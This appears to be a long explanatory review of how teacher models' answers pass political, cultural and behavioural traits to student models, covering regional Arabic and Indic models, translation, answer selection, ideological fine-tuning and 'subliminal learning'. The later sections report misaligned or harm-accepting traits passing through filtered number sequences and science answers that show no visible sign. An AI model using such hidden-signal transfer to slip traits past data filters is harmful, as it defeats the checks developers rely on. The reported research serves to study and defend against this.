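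These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the Indian training data. Some of the Indic models started from base models, but Agarwal and colleagues compared them with assistants that Meta, Google or Mistral had trained separately. The gap between results on Indian and American questions may also partly reflect the questions themselves, since the two sets weren't matched for difficulty.

Finally, 115 Indians wrote short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for time off. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. The texts written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unassisted ones than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559, where 1 means identical). Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue to a participant who chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival. Of its first suggestions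 for a food or public figure, 92% were not Indian.

When Sarvam-M was told that the user was Indian, all its first suggestions were Indian, but its descriptions stayed generic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A test that only counts Indian foods and festivals would not have detected this.

All of this describes an earlier generation of models. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)* now directs developers to a newer model, Sarvam-105B.

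### Who wrote the answers these models trained on

The developers' own accounts show how large a part other models played in training these regional models.

AceGPT is the clearest case, because OpenAI's models were involved at almost every stage. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*, describe how they built it:

- They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 on Arabic and English text.
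- They collected questions in Arabic from the website Quora and had GPT-4 answer them in Arabic.
- They translated the questions in several English datasets, including Alpaca, and had GPT-4 write new answers in Arabic. They also added ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with OpenAI's models, in its original form.
- For preference training, GPT-4 chose the better of two AceGPT answers. The researchers kept the 12,000 pairs on which it made the same choice when they swapped the order, and added 12,000 from public datasets.
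- GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the main cultural test, more than 8,000 yes-or-no questions. Arabic speakers revised about 2,500 of them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then got the highest score on the test it had written (75.6%), just ahead of the larger AceGPT model (75.0%). Its lead was bigger on the revised questions, 79.0% to 74.6%, so the result doesn't depend only on unchecked questions. A test written by an OpenAI model is a weak check on whether a student model has picked up the outlook of OpenAI's models. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) also relies on an OpenAI model, using GPT-4o to grade cultural alignment.

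Nguyen and Ahmad cite AceGPT as evidence that training a model for a culture doesn't move it towards that culture. They tested the 7-billion-parameter version but couldn't place it on the map because it gave no usable answer about national pride across the 30 wordings. It gave only four usable answers on the importance of God. As an illustration, which they don't treat as a valid position, they filled in the midpoint for national pride, and AceGPT was then near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe but not near any in the Middle East.

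Even if they did, that would not show what the training had changed, because the study didn't include Llama 2, the starting model. It also would not point to GPT-4 as the source, because the illustrative position is more than 3 units from GPT-4o, the study's closest substitute for AceGPT's teacher.

The one direct comparison between AceGPT and its teacher, GPT-4, also shows no sign of inheritance. Huang and colleagues asked several models 20 questions in Arabic that called for people's names. Half of the people AceGPT named were Arabic (31 of 62), compared with 39% for GPT-4 (22 of 56). The samples are small, but AceGPT was less Western than its teacher on this measure.

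The prompts seem to have made a large difference. In a separate comparison, a version trained only on the Arabic Alpaca data scored 50.5% on the cultural test. Adding the Quora questions gave the best result, 65.5%, and adding ShareGPT gave the worst, 38.6%. OpenAI's models generated the answers in all of these datasets, so a difference between companies can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that ShareGPT reflects Western values. But ShareGPT also differs in format and language, and a model's score on a yes-or-no test can change because it answers "yes" more often.

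The Indic models have more mixed origins. Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Airavata* that they did not use data generated by proprietary models like GPT-4, but they did use other models' answers. One dataset contains Llama 2 70B's answers to prompts, and another contains conversations with 25 language models. Together these make up about 100,000 of the 385,000 training examples. A developer who reads only the statement about GPT-4 could easily conclude that people wrote all the examples.

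Sarvam AI found a teacher model's political views in the data it collected to train Sarvam-M. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, the company compared answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the best ones in formal Indian languages. One collected answer, about the drawing of US electoral districts, began by calling elections an internal affair of the United States and went on to praise the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to a "shared future for mankind". Sarvam AI doesn't name the model that wrote it, but the DeepSeek models are the obvious candidates.

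The company used Llama 3.3 70B to search the examples for political slant and replaced the answers it flagged, about 0.5% of the total. It also rewrote about 5% of the examples to make them more relevant to India. So a teacher's political outlook did reach the collected answers. It is unknown whether any of it reached the finished model, and the lean that Agarwal and colleagues found in Sarvam-M was towards American opinion.

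Any of these models may have inherited a Western outlook from its teacher, but nobody has shown this by changing only the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesise that the Indic models' results come from Western pretraining text and translated training data. The role of pretraining text is worth taking seriously because Krutrim-2 still leans towards the United States, even though an Indian company appears to have trained it from scratch.

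### What translation carries over

Many developers of regional models start from English datasets because there are few good ones in their own language. Agarwal and colleagues report that the makers of Airavata, Nanda and Gajendra all machine-translated English training data into Hindi or other Indian languages. The translated answers keep most of their original content.

The examples are the most visible thing to survive translation, so a student trained on an Arabic translation of Alpaca learns to write Arabic sentences about people such as John Smith. Huang and colleagues counted the names in the datasets they used. The most common people in Alpaca were John, John Smith, Alice, Mary and Harry Potter, and the most common organisations included Apple and Amazon. In the Arabic Quora questions, the Prophet, Mohammed and Ali were among the most common people, and Egypt was the most common place.

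Translation also preserves the norms in an answer, so translating an answer can give a very different result from asking the question again in the other language. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in English and in Arabic whether a woman is forbidden to confess her love to a man. In English, it answered that she isn't and that social norms have evolved. In Arabic, it also said that this isn't necessarily forbidden, but it answered in terms of Islamic teaching, said she should be modest, and suggested that her family could act as an intermediary. Translating the English answer would have given the student model fluent Arabic text that didn't mention religion or family.

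This is only one example, and asking in another language may not always have that effect. Tao and colleagues cite work on 14 countries and languages in which changing the language did not make models' answers match local surveys.

Assumptions about institutions are harder to spot. An English answer about renting a flat might tell the reader to check their credit score and take a dispute to a small claims court. A good Hindi translation would keep both pieces of advice, even if a tenant in Lucknow would have to do something else. A student trained on the translation may learn the advice as if it applied in India. The answer contains no political opinion, so a filter for political slant would let it through.

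Ordinary checks on translation quality don't help either. Gala and colleagues translated each Hindi example back into English and kept it only if the result was close enough to the original. This removes garbled text, but faithful translations that mention John Smith or the small claims court pass easily. An example adapted to Indian life would be more likely to fail.

Having the teacher write new answers in the target language, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids copying the norms of its English answers but leaves the questions unchanged. One prompt in Sarvam AI's collection asks for a career plan for Sarah, who wants to move from hospitality into technology and needs networking events to attend. Even the best Tamil answer will still be about Sarah and her networking events unless someone rewrites the prompt. Collecting questions from people who live in the country also addresses this problem,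 and Huang and colleagues' results with Quora suggest that it is worth the effort. But no study here compares translated answers, new answers and local questions with everything else held fixed, so the size of each effect is unknown.

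## Choosing prompts and answers that express a view

A student model picks up a political or cultural view most directly by training on answers that state or assume it. The choice of which prompts to use and which answers to keep can make the student more one-sided than its teacher, or even give it the opposite leaning.

### Three ways to collect answers from one teacher

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 differently worded prompts about whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. The teacher supports the charge (view A) in 70% of its answers and opposes it (view B) in 30%, whatever the wording.

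The developer could sample one answer per prompt. About 700 of the answers will then support the charge, give or take 30. If $p$ is the probability that the student supports it, the part of the training loss that depends on the view is, on average,

$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$. So the student learns the teacher's split, including its lean towards the charge.

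If the developer instead takes the teacher's most probable answer to each prompt, all 1,000 answers will probably support the charge, and training pushes $p$ towards 1. But the most probable answer may not express the more common view. If the supporting answers are worded in hundreds of ways and most of the opposing ones repeat a stock sentence, that sentence may be the most probable single answer, and the student would then learn only the minority view.

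A third option is to have the teacher write several answers to each prompt and have a judge, usually another language model, keep the best one. If each of the $n$ answers independently has a 30% chance of expressing view B, and the judge always prefers view A, the judge keeps a view B answer only when all $n$ answers express that view. The share of view A in the training data is therefore $1 - 0.3^n$.

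| How the developer picks each answer | Share supporting the charge |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 70% |
| The likeliest answer | usually 100% |
| Best of two, judge slightly prefers support | 74% |
| Best of two, judge always prefers support | 91% |
| Best of four, judge always prefers support | 99% |
| Best of four, judge always prefers opposition | 24% |

The slight preference in the third row means that the judge picks the supporting answer 60% of the time when the two answers disagree. It may do so for reasons unrelated to politics, such as the length of the answer. The shift of four percentage points accumulates if each student becomes the teacher of the next. With the same judge, the share of supporting answers reaches 87% after five rounds.

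*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that a model repeatedly retrained on its own answers, always filtered by the same score, converges to the answers that had the highest score at the start, and all other answers disappear. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting scores to keep the variety. In the example, a developer could use a judge that always prefers support for half of the prompts and one that always prefers opposition for the other half. With two answers per prompt, 91% of the selected answers in the first half and 49% in the second would express support, which averages out to the original 70%.

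Model judges that appear politically neutral may still be biased. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score three responses on a scale where positive numbers mean left. The left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. A developer who keeps only answers that such judges score near zero may therefore select answers slightly to the right of balance. However, the test used only one balanced response, which may have leaned slightly itself.

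### One answer per prompt or several

The example had 1,000 prompts on one issue. A general training set might have only one prompt about city driving charges, and a single sampled answer can't preserve the teacher's 70/30 split. If ten developers each train a student on one sampled answer, about seven students will learn only to support the charges and three only to oppose them. The split then appears only across the ten students as a group.

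Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, put this in general terms. They measure the spread of a model's possible answers by its entropy $H$, which is zero when the model always gives the same answer. With $p_T$ for the teacher's distribution and $p_S$ for that of a student trained on one sampled answer per prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p_S)] \le H(\mathbb{E}[p_S]) \le H(p_T).$$

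The first inequality always holds, because averaging several distributions can't reduce the spread below their average spread. The second assumes that all the students pooled together vary no more than the teacher. Cui and Pei checked this assumption with an approximate measure, and it held for at least 99.96% of their prompts.

Cui and Pei trained ten copies of DistilGPT2 on answers to biomedical questions from a larger teacher, GPT-2. With one answer per question, the students' answers covered a visibly narrower range than the teacher's. The average similarity between a student's answers and those of human experts, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.319 to 0.346 with three answers per question and 0.353 with five. The students also became more likely to vary on the same questions as the teacher ($R^2$ rose from 0.071 to 0.109 and 0.138).

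In that last result, the extra answers may have made the students better at the task without passing on much of the teacher's uncertainty, because a student trained directly on the experts' answers, without the teacher, scored 0.151 on the same measure. In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, 20 students trained on one fixed set of answers varied slightly more than the teacher. The researchers consider this difference negligible, but it means the narrowing depends on the set-up.

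GPT-2 is also a very small model by current standards, and none of the questions were political. The logic of the ten students should still apply to an assistant trained today, but no one knows how strong the effect would be, because a large model can also learn about an issue from prompts on related issues.

### Training a model to take a side

Slanted answers can certainly move a student. In the study that gave political questionnaires to 24 chat models, Rozado also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

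- LeftWingGPT trained on 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens) from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and from books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz.
- RightWingGPT trained on 31,848 snippets (6.8 million tokens) from magazines such as *National Review* and from books by writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell.
- DepolarizingGPT trained on 14,293 longer snippets (17.1 million tokens) from a think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution, and from a book by Steve McIntosh. It was meant to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives.

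Each set also included answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written from the intended point of view. On the four two-axis tests that Rozado charted, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT ended up closer to the centre on average. The other seven tests gave similar results. Rozado describes and charts the shifts but doesn't give figures for their size.

It is unclear how much of this came from the synthetic answers, because Rozado doesn't report their share and never trained a model on them alone. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained models only on synthetic answers. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, without obvious political labels, to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including guns, immigration and race. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5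 on 1,000 of these answers at a time, all on one subject and from one side.

GPT-4 graded the students' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), so the largest possible shift was 2. Some of GPT-3.5's shifts to the right came close to that. The students also shifted on subjects missing from their training data, even though the researchers had removed questions that touched on more than one subject. For example, training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly to the right on science. As few as 100 slanted answers were enough to shift a model, and so was a training set in which 2% of the examples were slanted.

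GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both lean left by default on most tests, but with instructions, both wrote answers that moved the students trained on them to the right. The students learned the position in the answers even when it differed from the teacher's default. A teacher's own leaning therefore matters mainly when the developer's prompts don't specify which view to express.

Ordinary training data contains about as much slanted text as the smallest dose in that experiment. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had two language models classify about 145,000 fine-tuning examples from Olmo 3 Instruct, leaving out code and mathematics. The models labelled 2.27% as left-leaning and 0.36% as right-leaning, a ratio of about six to one. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text was less than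 two to one.

The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 wrote to be partisan, while many of the Olmo examples are probably milder. Classifying whole examples also doesn't show whether the imbalance comes from the prompts or from the teachers' answers. Ceron and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's positions on eight policy issues closely matched those in its fine-tuning data (a correlation of 0.96). But the base model's positions already matched its pretraining data almost as well (0.92), so the fine-tuning data may have added little.

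### Raising the share of biased data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, varied the amount of biased text more systematically, using gender and culture instead of party politics. They took real biographies and answers to international surveys and had Llama 3.1 8B write more of both. They then trained the same model on mixtures in which its own text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the training set.

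They used six kinds of prompt to bring out bias. Three described one person, either by a single trait such as gender, by several traits at once (a 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture), or only by a name such as María. The other three described two people in the same ways and asked for a comparison. One of these asked for a biography of "the outstanding one" of two colleagues.

The main test for gender was identifying a person's profession from a biography. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's with every kind of prompt and every share of synthetic text. The salaries the model recommended rose for both men and women, but usually more for men. Prompts that openly compared two people were among the most harmful, as were prompts that gave only a name, which would be much harder to spot in a training set.

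For culture, the effect depended on the task. The model got worse at tasks directly about prejudice, such as detecting misogyny or insults in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish texts. Even a small share of synthetic data had this effect, and larger shares did more harm. A developer who tested only spam detection would have missed this, because shares of 10 or 20% generally improved results on less closely related tasks, such as detecting spam or vulgar language. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra data helped the model generalise.

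They also repeated the training over several rounds, each time mixing new real biographies with an equal amount of synthetic ones. The prompt for the synthetic biographies was neutral and mentioned only a profession, but repeating the training still made the bias worse. From round to round, the recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model chose fewer candidates with Arabic names. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for men as well as women.

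The direction of the bias is hard to predict from the synthetic text. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions, including software engineer, but its accuracy on women's biographies still fell. Four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, changed in the same direction as Llama on salaries and hiring. GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model moved the other way, in favour of women. Li and colleagues think GPT-4o mini's earlier training in fairness may explain its result.

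These experiments have two important limits as evidence of inheritance. In most of them the researchers asked for the bias, so the results don't show how much a teacher would introduce by itself. The main experiments also train a model on its own output, with no separate teacher. They are still a useful baseline because they show that a student's biases can change without another model's influence. A developer who sees a similar change after training on a stronger model's answers can't assume the teacher caused it. The fixes that Li and colleagues tried had mixed results.

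### Which subjects to include

Leaving out political prompts doesn't make a student neutral. Users will still ask about politics, and the student will answer from what its starting model had learned. Training on prompts that don't look political may also shift its views.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers from a stronger model. Answers about economics that leaned right or left moved GPT-4.1 in the same direction on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Sixty-two practical questions about business and finance, answered with a similar slant, produced about three quarters of the effect. Fifty workplace questions focused on diversity produced 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics set.

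The shifts were much smaller on an outside test based on American survey questions. The model scored 0.05 before either training, 0.01 after the right-leaning training and 0.07 after the left-leaning training. Still, a developer should check for slant in prompts about pay, hiring and markets as well as those about elections.

Mixing ordinary assistant data with the slanted answers reduces their effect, but not reliably. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary data, the model trained on left-leaning answers kept about half its shift, while the one trained on right-leaning answers remained clearly different from the original model in only two of ten areas.

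They also suggest a quick check before training. The developer puts five of the planned examples into the starting model's prompt, asks it about other subjects, and repeats this with different examples. The answers tend to move in the direction that training would move them. Training usually moves them further, though, and sometimes moves them on subjects where the check showed no change, so a clean result doesn't prove the data is safe.

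### How many answers to sample

If an issue appears in only one prompt, sampling a few extra answers may still leave out one of the teacher's views. In the example where the teacher supports the charge in 70% of its answers, the chance that all $n$ sampled answers support it is $0.7^n$, which is 17% for five answers and 3% for ten.

Ten differently worded prompts with one answer each are as likely to produce a given mix of views as ten answers to one prompt, as long as the wording doesn't change how often the teacher expresses each view. Using ten prompts is probably better, because the student is also trained on more ways of asking the question. Cui and Pei didn't compare the two approaches.

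A developer who wants to filter for quality can first sort the answers by view and then have the judge pick the best within each group. The judge then never compares an answer that supports the charge with one that opposes it. The developer has to decide what proportion of answers should come from each group, which sampling doesn't require. The teacher happened to produce a 70/30 split, but there is no particular reason for a student to keep it.

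### Whether to ask for several viewpoints

A student that has learned a 70/30 split between two views will still give most users only one of them in any one conversation. To avoid this, the developer can ask the teacher to present both views in every answer, so that even the student's most likely answer contains both. DepolarizingGPT suggests that training on such material can work.

But asking for balanced answers doesn't guarantee a neutral result. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on "balanced" economics answers, and it moved to the right. The answers may have leaned right, or GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of them. Either way, the developer has to test the student as well as read the answers.

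Asking a teacher to speak for a particular group is riskier. When Li and colleagues told Llama to answer survey questions as someone influenced by a given culture, its answers differed considerably from those of real people. The gap was larger for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. A student trained on such answers would learn the teacher's portrayal of Arab views, for example, so real survey answers or texts by people from the culture are a better source.

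Some questions shouldn't get a both-sides answer, as the Arabic-speaking raters in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* complained. Presenting two sides on a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, would teach the student to doubt something well established. The developer therefore has to decide which prompts are contested before asking the teacher for several views, and people in the countries where the student will be used may disagree about which ones are.

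## Traits that pass through answers about unrelated subjects

Experiments have shown that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher's answers about unrelated subjects. Answers about subjects such as geometry, cooking or code make up most of a training set, so a developer could balance every answer on a contested question and the student might still pick up the teacher's outlook from the rest. It is less clear which pairs of teacher and student this affects, and whether it happens with political and cultural views.

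### Neutral prompts

In an early test in 2024, Shimabucoro and colleagues trained student models on Llama 2 7B's or Mixtral-8x7B's answers to the everyday Alpaca prompts, which were not chosen to bring out prejudice. In two of the six teacher-student pairs, a model trained on its own answers.

The students' overall scores on tests of social stereotyping changed by up to 36%, with the largest change in Mixtral after it trained on Llama's answers. Llama 2 13B's score for bias about disability rose by 80% after it trained on the smaller Llama's answers, though only from 7.7% to 13.9%. The changes didn't always bring a student's score closer to its teacher's, so they are weak evidence of inheritance. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six students. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes models forget some of their earlier safety training, which could happen with any teacher.

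The students picked up some of their teachers' preferences about answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues had them choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. After training on Llama's answers, Mixtral agreed with people 9.9 percentage points less often and preferred answers from Llama models 4.4 points more often. When Mixtral was trained on its own answers instead, both measures changed by less than one point. A developer who uses such a student to judge answers would therefore be selecting them partly by its teacher's standards.

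A neutral prompt, such as a request for a story about a nurse and a surgeon, can still produce a visibly slanted answer. To test whether a trait can pass without any visible sign, researchers need answers that cannot visibly express it.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used sequences of numbers. Their main experiment had five steps:

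1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt that began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This was the teacher.
2. They asked it 30,000 times to continue a sequence of numbers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded replies in the wrong format and kept 10,000 of the rest at random. These contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the sequences, going through them ten times. This was the student.
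5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano named owls 12% of the time before it was trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer owls, and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Its answers shifted toward the teacher's preference for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Numbers from a teacher with no system prompt had no comparable effect, and numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer a different animal didn't make the student name owls more often. The change therefore depended on the teacher's preference, even though nobody could see that preference in the data. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

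They also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code makes it give harmful or hostile answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The researchers had this model write number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored", compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. It also made 2% more false statements on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

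Worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect. The researchers discarded wrong solutions and any that another model rated even slightly misaligned, which removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

The traits don't seem to pass through hints in the data that a model can see but people can't. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, its choice of animal didn't change. The traits also failed to pass between different models, which is stronger evidence against hints, because a hint about owls should mean much the same to any model.

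### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues tried every combination of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 as teacher and student. They tested only animal preferences that both models in a pair could pass to copies of themselves. Among pairs of different models, preferences passed reliably only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. According to an OpenAI developer, these two share a starting point that the smaller versions don't. Preferences also didn't pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

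They proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with identical parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the teacher takes one small training step $\Delta_T$ that makes it more likely to name owls. Let the matrix $J$ describe how a small change in the parameters changes the outputs on the student's training prompts, which may be about anything. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, that step is

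$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A positive product means the student's step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student also becomes more likely to name owls. The product is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student is copying.

The argument fails if the two models start with different parameters. Their outputs then reflect every difference between the models, and the parameter change that encodes a preference for owls in one may have a different effect in the other.

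The theorem covers only one very small step and gives only the direction of the change, while a real student takes many steps on sampled text. Cloud and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on random images and copied only extra teacher outputs unrelated to digits, but it still learned to recognise digits well. This worked only when the two networks had the same or closely matched starting points.

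This is reassuring for an outsider who trains a Llama or Qwen model on GPT's answers, because those models don't share a starting model with GPT. A company that trains a new model on answers from an earlier version of it has more reason to worry. Cloud and colleagues also warn that two different models might become similar enough for traits to pass between them if the student first learns to imitate the teacher closely, which is common in industry.

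### What the student copies

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the student. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a behaviour such as talking about cats.

To find the vector that corresponds to a teacher's system prompt, the researchers compared the model's activations $h$ with and without that prompt, averaged over many questions $x$:

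$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

They calculated $v_{\text{student}}$ similarly, from the difference between the student's activations before and after training. As training went on, the student's vector aligned more closely with the teacher's. For students of a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

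When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the teacher's preference for the animal, although the system prompt was still in place. Adding the student's vector to a model that had not been trained on the numbers gave that model the preference. Undoing the change along that vector in a trained student removed more than half of its preference, so the vector accounts for much of the effect but perhaps not all of it.

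The teacher's vector helps predict which traits will pass. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly the vector alone could make an untrained Qwen2.5-7B name the animal. The result correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained student named it. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences. A developer could try the same check on a political leaning before training, but they tested it only on animals.

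It also suggests why different models rarely pass traits to each other this way. Adding a vector changes which numbers a model chooses in ways specific to that model, and only a student with similar internal representations can recover the vector from those numbers. Qwen2.5-7B got better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers when steered with its vector for the trait, but Olmo 3 got worse at predicting Qwen's numbers when steered with its own vector for the same trait.

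A student may also end up with a preference close to the teacher's, but not the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on data from a teacher with trait $z$ changes the probability of every possible answer $z'$, averaged over questions $q$:

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}.$$

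Zhao and Zhong trained students on the answers of teachers that loved a particular colour, animal or city, with teacher and student always starting from the same model. In 75% of 900 cases, the student's probability of giving at least one other answer rose more than its probability of naming the teacher's favourite. In 56%, the probability of an answer from the same group as the favourite rose more, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

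If political preferences transfer the way colour preferences do, a student whose teacher favours one tax might come to favour a similar one. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to ask the student about similar positions as well as the teacher's exact view.

### How much depends on the training settings

Subliminal learning is unreliable, even when the teacher and student share a starting model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a teacher with a system prompt in only one of four models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals instead of numbers. The student's preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but by only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The change for owls, the best-known example, was not statistically significant.

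Some of this variation comes from how the developer trains the student. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small addition to each matrix of them,

$$\Delta W = BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. Their rank limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting how much a model changes during training can make it pick up more of an unwanted trait. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of the model that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 87% of the time after training with LoRA at rank 1, the most restrictive setting. Penalties on large changes to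 the parameters also strengthened the effect. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported each method at the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that passed on the preference most strongly.

More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800, so repeating a small dataset was no substitute for having more data. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that a general preference for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of sequences, so anything that favours simple changes also favours the preference.

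Once they used enough different examples, Feng and colleagues also produced subliminal learning without either LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. This corrects earlier claims by Blank and colleagues, who had found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning and had argued that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser.

The teacher's training also affects how much of a trait transfers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) kept the student's settings fixed and changed only those for fine-tuning the teacher, a small base model called Pythia-160M, and the amount of transfer varied widely. A developer who finds no trace of a trait in one trial run therefore can't assume that it will be absent after a run with more data or another method.

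### Two teachers with opposite attitudes to harm

Tang and Yen (2026) show in *Imprinting* that a student trained on ordinary written answers can inherit its teacher's traits even when the two start from different models. The experiments with numbers suggest that a different starting model protects the student from this.

They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B by training copies of it on 22 short scenarios that each end with a decision. They trained one copy towards the ending that accepts a risk of harm to people and the other towards the ending that avoids it. They then tested both on ManagerBench, in which a model acting as a manager must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the risk in 25% of ManagerBench scenarios, the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%, and the original Qwen3-32B in 51%. All three did about equally well on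 tests of general ability.

Tang and Yen drew the training data from 16,364 questions in science and related subjects. They kept only the questions that every version of the teacher, including a control version, had answered correctly at least once. For each question, they used one correct answer from each teacher. Every student therefore trained on correct answers to the same questions, and none of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, all built from different starting models than the teachers.

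All three students got better at the kind of questions they had trained on, and they also took on their teacher's attitude. The table shows how often the Qwen3-32B teachers and the two students with the largest differences avoided harm. The students in the last two rows wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions and the teacher only scored them, which is the newer form of distillation that Lambert describes.

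| Model tested | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Qwen3-32B teacher itself | 25% | 51% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its answers | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on its answers | 28% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its scores | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on its scores | 33% | 40% | 43% |

The two teachers were 31 percentage points apart. Their Qwen2.5-7B students were 28 points apart and their Granite students 23, so most of the difference passed through answers about science. The Granite result is more striking because Qwen2.5-7B comes from the same company as the teacher. The Ministral-8B students ranked in the same order. Training on scores alone had a smaller effect, but the students of the two opposed teachers still differed significantly.

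The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk, although ManagerBench scores the practical choice as correct in those cases. They may therefore have learned something closer to general caution than to concern for people.

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and much less passed to the students. Ministral-8B showed the same order with smaller differences, and Granite's students hardly differed. The Mistral teachers were 27 points apart, almost as far apart as the Qwen teachers, so a smaller contrast between teachers is unlikely to be the main reason less passed on. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

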